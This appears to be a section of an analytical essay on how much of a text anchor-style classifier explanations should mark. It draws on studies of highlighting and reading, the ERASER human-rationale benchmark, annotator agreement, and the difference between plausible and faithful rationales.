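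The evidence for this explanation is thin. The failures come from seven papers, and Lorch gives another possible reason for four of them. Fowler and Barker's first experiment and one other study measured only overall performance, which can hide a gain on the marked parts. Two more used four or five kinds of marking at once, and readers may not have worked out what each kind meant. That leaves three papers, including the one that marked only 10% of the text, or 20 words out of 200. That is not much highlighting, and another experiment found a benefit with 46% of the text marked, as Lorch also points out. The experiments also differed in their texts and tests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount marked.

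The highest proportion in the review is 46%, and the result at that proportion was a success. The review has no results for explanations that use more than half of a document, which Lopardo and colleagues dismiss.

Studies outside the review add little about how much text to mark. Shebilske and Rotondo, in *Typographical and Spatial Cues that Facilitate Learning from Textbooks*, gave 96 undergraduates about ten minutes to study a 2,866-word excerpt from a biology textbook. The results suggested that capitals and a special layout helped, but the experiment compared only one marked version with a standard one. The experiment in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) emphasised about half of the facts in texts of 95 to 115 words. It used that amount so that participants couldn't learn which type of fact the questions would cover. It too compared only one amount with plain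 text.

Highlighting doesn't always help, even on average. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* (2024) tested 170 university students reading on a screen. Neither their own highlighting nor the experimenters' highlighting was effective by itself, but what students chose to highlight contributed to their literal comprehension.

### The isolation effect

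Lorch compares the benefit of marking to the isolation effect (or von Restorff effect) found in experiments where people learn lists. If one word in a list is red and the rest are black, people tend to remember the red word better than they would in an all-black list. The effect comes from the contrast with the other words, so it should weaken as more words are red and vanish when all of them are. Blohm (1986), in *The Effect of Structural Cueing and Decision Type for Improving Retention*, tested coloured marking in technical text on a computer and also concluded that distinctiveness explained its effect.

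Marking might also work by showing readers where to spend their time. In 1989 Lorch called this reasonable but untested. *Blue hypertext is a perfect design decision* (2016) provides some evidence from eye tracking. Readers spent longer in total on words that were blue, underlined or both than on plain black words, mainly because they reread them.

Suppose a reader has a fixed amount of time for a text in which the anchor's words are marked, and spends twice as long on each marked word as on each unmarked one. If the anchor makes up a share s of the words, each marked word gets 2/(1 + s) times as long as it would in a plain text, and each unmarked word gets 1/(1 + s) times as long.

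| Share marked | Time on each marked word | Time on each unmarked word |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +82% | −9% |
| 30% | +54% | −23% |
| 50% | +33% | −33% |
| 70% | +18% | −41% |
| 90% | +5% | −47% |

The factor of two is invented, but with any fixed factor, the gain for marked words shrinks steadily as their share grows, with no sudden change at half. This is one of the few arguments in which the share matters more than the number of words. Sixty marked words in a 600-word article get a much larger boost than six in an eleven-word review.

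The two explanations lead to different predictions about texts with most of their words marked. If marking works by directing readers' time, they should remember the few unmarked words worst, as in the bottom row of the table. If it works by contrast, those words should stand out, like one black word in a red list, and readers should remember them well. The amounts of marking in Lorch's review are too low to decide between the two. The answer would be useful to designers because, if contrast matters most, highlighting a 90% anchor would draw readers to the words the model can do without. It would then be better to mark the free words and label them as such.

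### A limit of 150 words

Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel varied how much readers could highlight in *Constrained Highlighting in a Document Reader Can Improve Reading Comprehension* (2024). The University of Waterloo's *Less highlighting may mean more learning* describes the experiment. The 127 participants read a short story on a screen in one of three groups. One group could not highlight, another could highlight up to 150 words, and the third could highlight as much as they liked. A day later, everyone had five minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions about the story.

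The group with limited highlighting scored 11% higher than the group with unlimited highlighting and 19% higher than the group with none. MIT's profile *Nikhita Joshi*, which includes the researcher's own summary, describes the limited group as significantly better than both others. The University of Waterloo equates the differences with one to two letter grades, so the figures are probably percentage points, which would be roughly two and four questions out of 20. The groups' reading times did not differ noticeably.

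This is evidence that people can highlight too much, but it doesn't show that heavy highlighting does harm. The figures imply that the unlimited group still scored about 8 points higher than the group that highlighted nothing (or 7% higher, if the percentages are relative). Too little highlighting may also be a problem. In an earlier, similar experiment, Joshi and Vogel tried limits of 50, 150 and 250 words, and the 150-word group scored highest. Shen and colleagues found that their shortest rationales were not the most useful, although their readers had a different task.

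The limit was a number of words rather than a share of the story. A story that can support 20 questions is almost certainly longer than 300 words, so 150 words must have been well under half of it. Joshi thinks 150 words may be too few for long, complex documents, and suggests giving each section of a research paper its own limit, with a higher one for the results than for the related work. A limit for anchors could also depend on what the text contains.

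The bigger difficulty in applying this experiment to anchors is that the readers did the highlighting themselves. Most said the limit made them concentrate on the most important parts of the story. They marked shorter passages and key words such as nouns, and some used a noun at the start of a sentence as a bookmark for the rest. A person who receives an anchor makes none of these choices. The limit may have helped because it made people think about what to mark. If so, a program that marks 150 words for them would not have the same effect.

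Remembering an anchor's words is also a poor substitute for understanding what the anchor is meant to show. A reader could remember every highlighted word of a review and still not know what the classifier would do if one were missing. Recall matters mainly when a reader applies an anchor later without seeing it, but Dyson and Gregory note in *Typographic Cueing on Screen* that studies of print find the clearest benefits when people recall the material immediately after reading.

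### How much people mark to justify a label

Human annotators do a task closer to that of the anchor software. They are given a text and a label and mark the parts of the text that support the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets of such annotations as a benchmark for models that give rationales.

The tasks vary widely. In Evidence Inference, the text is a full report of a medical trial, and the label is whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. BoolQ has yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, FEVER has claims to check against sources, and MultiRC has proposed answers to questions about a passage. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and e-SNLI has pairs of sentences labelled by how they relate logically.

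The table gives average lengths in tokens (words and punctuation marks). The numbers of marked tokens come from the benchmark's counts of marked passages and the average lengths of those passages. The shares are averages over documents, so they differ somewhat from the number of marked tokens divided by the average document length.

| Task | Text length | Tokens marked | Share marked | Agreement |
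|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | 51 | 1.3% | – |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 110 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 67 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | 327 | 47 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 50 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 7 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 4 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Annotators marked at most 30% of the text on average in every task. The share is higher for shorter texts, largely because the number of marked tokens varies less than the length of the text. A medical report is about fifteen times as long as a FEVER text, yet people marked about 50 tokens in each. Part of the reason is that annotators for most of the longer texts marked whole sentences, and 50 tokens is about two sentences. Still, the pattern resembles the one for anchors, which were about two words long in both film reviews and sentence pairs.

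People mark more of a text than the anchor software does. Bassan and colleagues' anchors averaged 10% of a sentence pair from SNLI, the collection on which e-SNLI is built, while annotators marked 27%. If people's own explanations indicate what they find natural, the software's anchors are rather short.

The averages are consistent with some individual explanations using more than half of a text. Fewer than 3% of the medical reports could have had more than half of their text marked, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.3%. For e-SNLI, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 55% of cases, which is too loose to be useful. In a sixteen-token pair, nine marked tokens would be more than half.

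The instructions also affect the share of the text that annotators mark. For e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If neither sentence settled whether the other was true, they could mark words only in the second, so they could not mark more than half of the pair when the sentences were equally long.

In CoS-E, the share of the text that annotators marked depends on whether the answer choices are counted. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) explains that annotators marked words in the question that justified the correct answer, then wrote an explanation based on those words. DeYoung and colleagues encode each question together with its five possible answers. If the question accounts for fewer than 15 of the 28 tokens, which seems likely, the seven or so marked tokens are about half of the question or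 more. People may well routinely mark more than half of some short texts, which the benchmark would not show because it counts the answers as well.

### Enough evidence or all of it

Asking annotators to justify a label can mean asking them to mark enough evidence for it or all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues say that rationales should by definition be sufficient for a prediction but need not be comprehensive, that is, include all the supporting evidence. To get comprehensive rationales for film reviews, they hired two fluent English speakers, who took about five minutes per review. For medical reports, they hired four medical professionals, who took about half an hour per report.

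Annotators marked 7% of the text in an ordinary validation set of film reviews and 19% in a comprehensive one. For medical reports, the shares were 1.4% and 4.5%. The sets contained different documents, but differences this large must mostly be due to what the annotators were asked to mark. People explaining the same kind of label can therefore mark two or three times as much text when asked for everything. An anchor corresponds to the smaller request, because it needs only enough words to keep the label. Even a perfect anchor would look too short compared with a comprehensive rationale.

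Even comprehensive rationales averaged far less than half of a film review. Reviews contain plot summaries, names and other material unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. An eleven-word review has less room for such material. None of the seven datasets consists of single-sentence reviews, so the most relevant case is missing here too.

### How far annotators agree

The last column of the table on human marking gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better for every dataset they measured. The highest value, 0.85 for FEVER, comes from only 24 documents.

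Some of the other values overstate agreement. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, each annotator is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. Film reviews had two annotators. On average, each had marked 99% of the words in the majority's rationale, but only 69% of the words each had marked were in that rationale. Most likely, the majority's rationale contained only words that both had marked, in which case about three in ten of the words that one annotator marked as evidence were not marked by the other.

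CoS-E has one of the two lowest values, and its agreement varies the most across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Its questions are so short that one extra word can noticeably change both the share of the text marked and the agreement. If one person marks seven words of a fourteen-word question and another marks eight, the first explanation covers exactly half the question and the second covers more than half, but few readers would notice a difference in how well they explain the answer.

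Annotators can be expected to disagree somewhat when a text has more than one sufficient rationale. If a reviewer calls a film both "superb" and "delightful", one annotator may highlight the first word and another the second. Similarly, on confident predictions the anchor software returned one of many possible anchors more or less at random. Agreement between people shows that a rationale is a natural choice, but low agreement doesn't make either person's choice insufficient.

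### A person's reasons and a model's reasons

Annotators explain why a label is right, while an anchor explains why a model gave it. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on it. Their results show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ greatly.

Researchers trained a classifier on film reviews and ranked the words of each review in several ways, including by LIME, by attention (weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text), and at random. They then scored each ranking on how well it matched the words that people had marked, and on how much the model's probability for its label fell, on average, when they deleted the top-ranked 1% to 50% of words.

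| Ranking | Match with people's marks | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 |

LIME's ranking matched people's marks hardly better than a random ranking did, but deleting its top words had three times the effect on the model. Someone who judged the ranking by its resemblance to human rationales would have dismissed the one that identified the most influential words. Deletion is only one test, and a text with half its words missing is an unusual input for a classifier, but the model was the same in all three rows.

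For the same reason, the short rationales that people produce can't set a limit on the length of anchors. A person who marks four words in a pair of sentences also relies on knowledge of English that isn't in those words, and nobody checks whether the label would stay the same if each of the other words had a 50% chance of being removed. A classifier that requires six particular words has a six-word anchor, even if two would be enough for every annotator.
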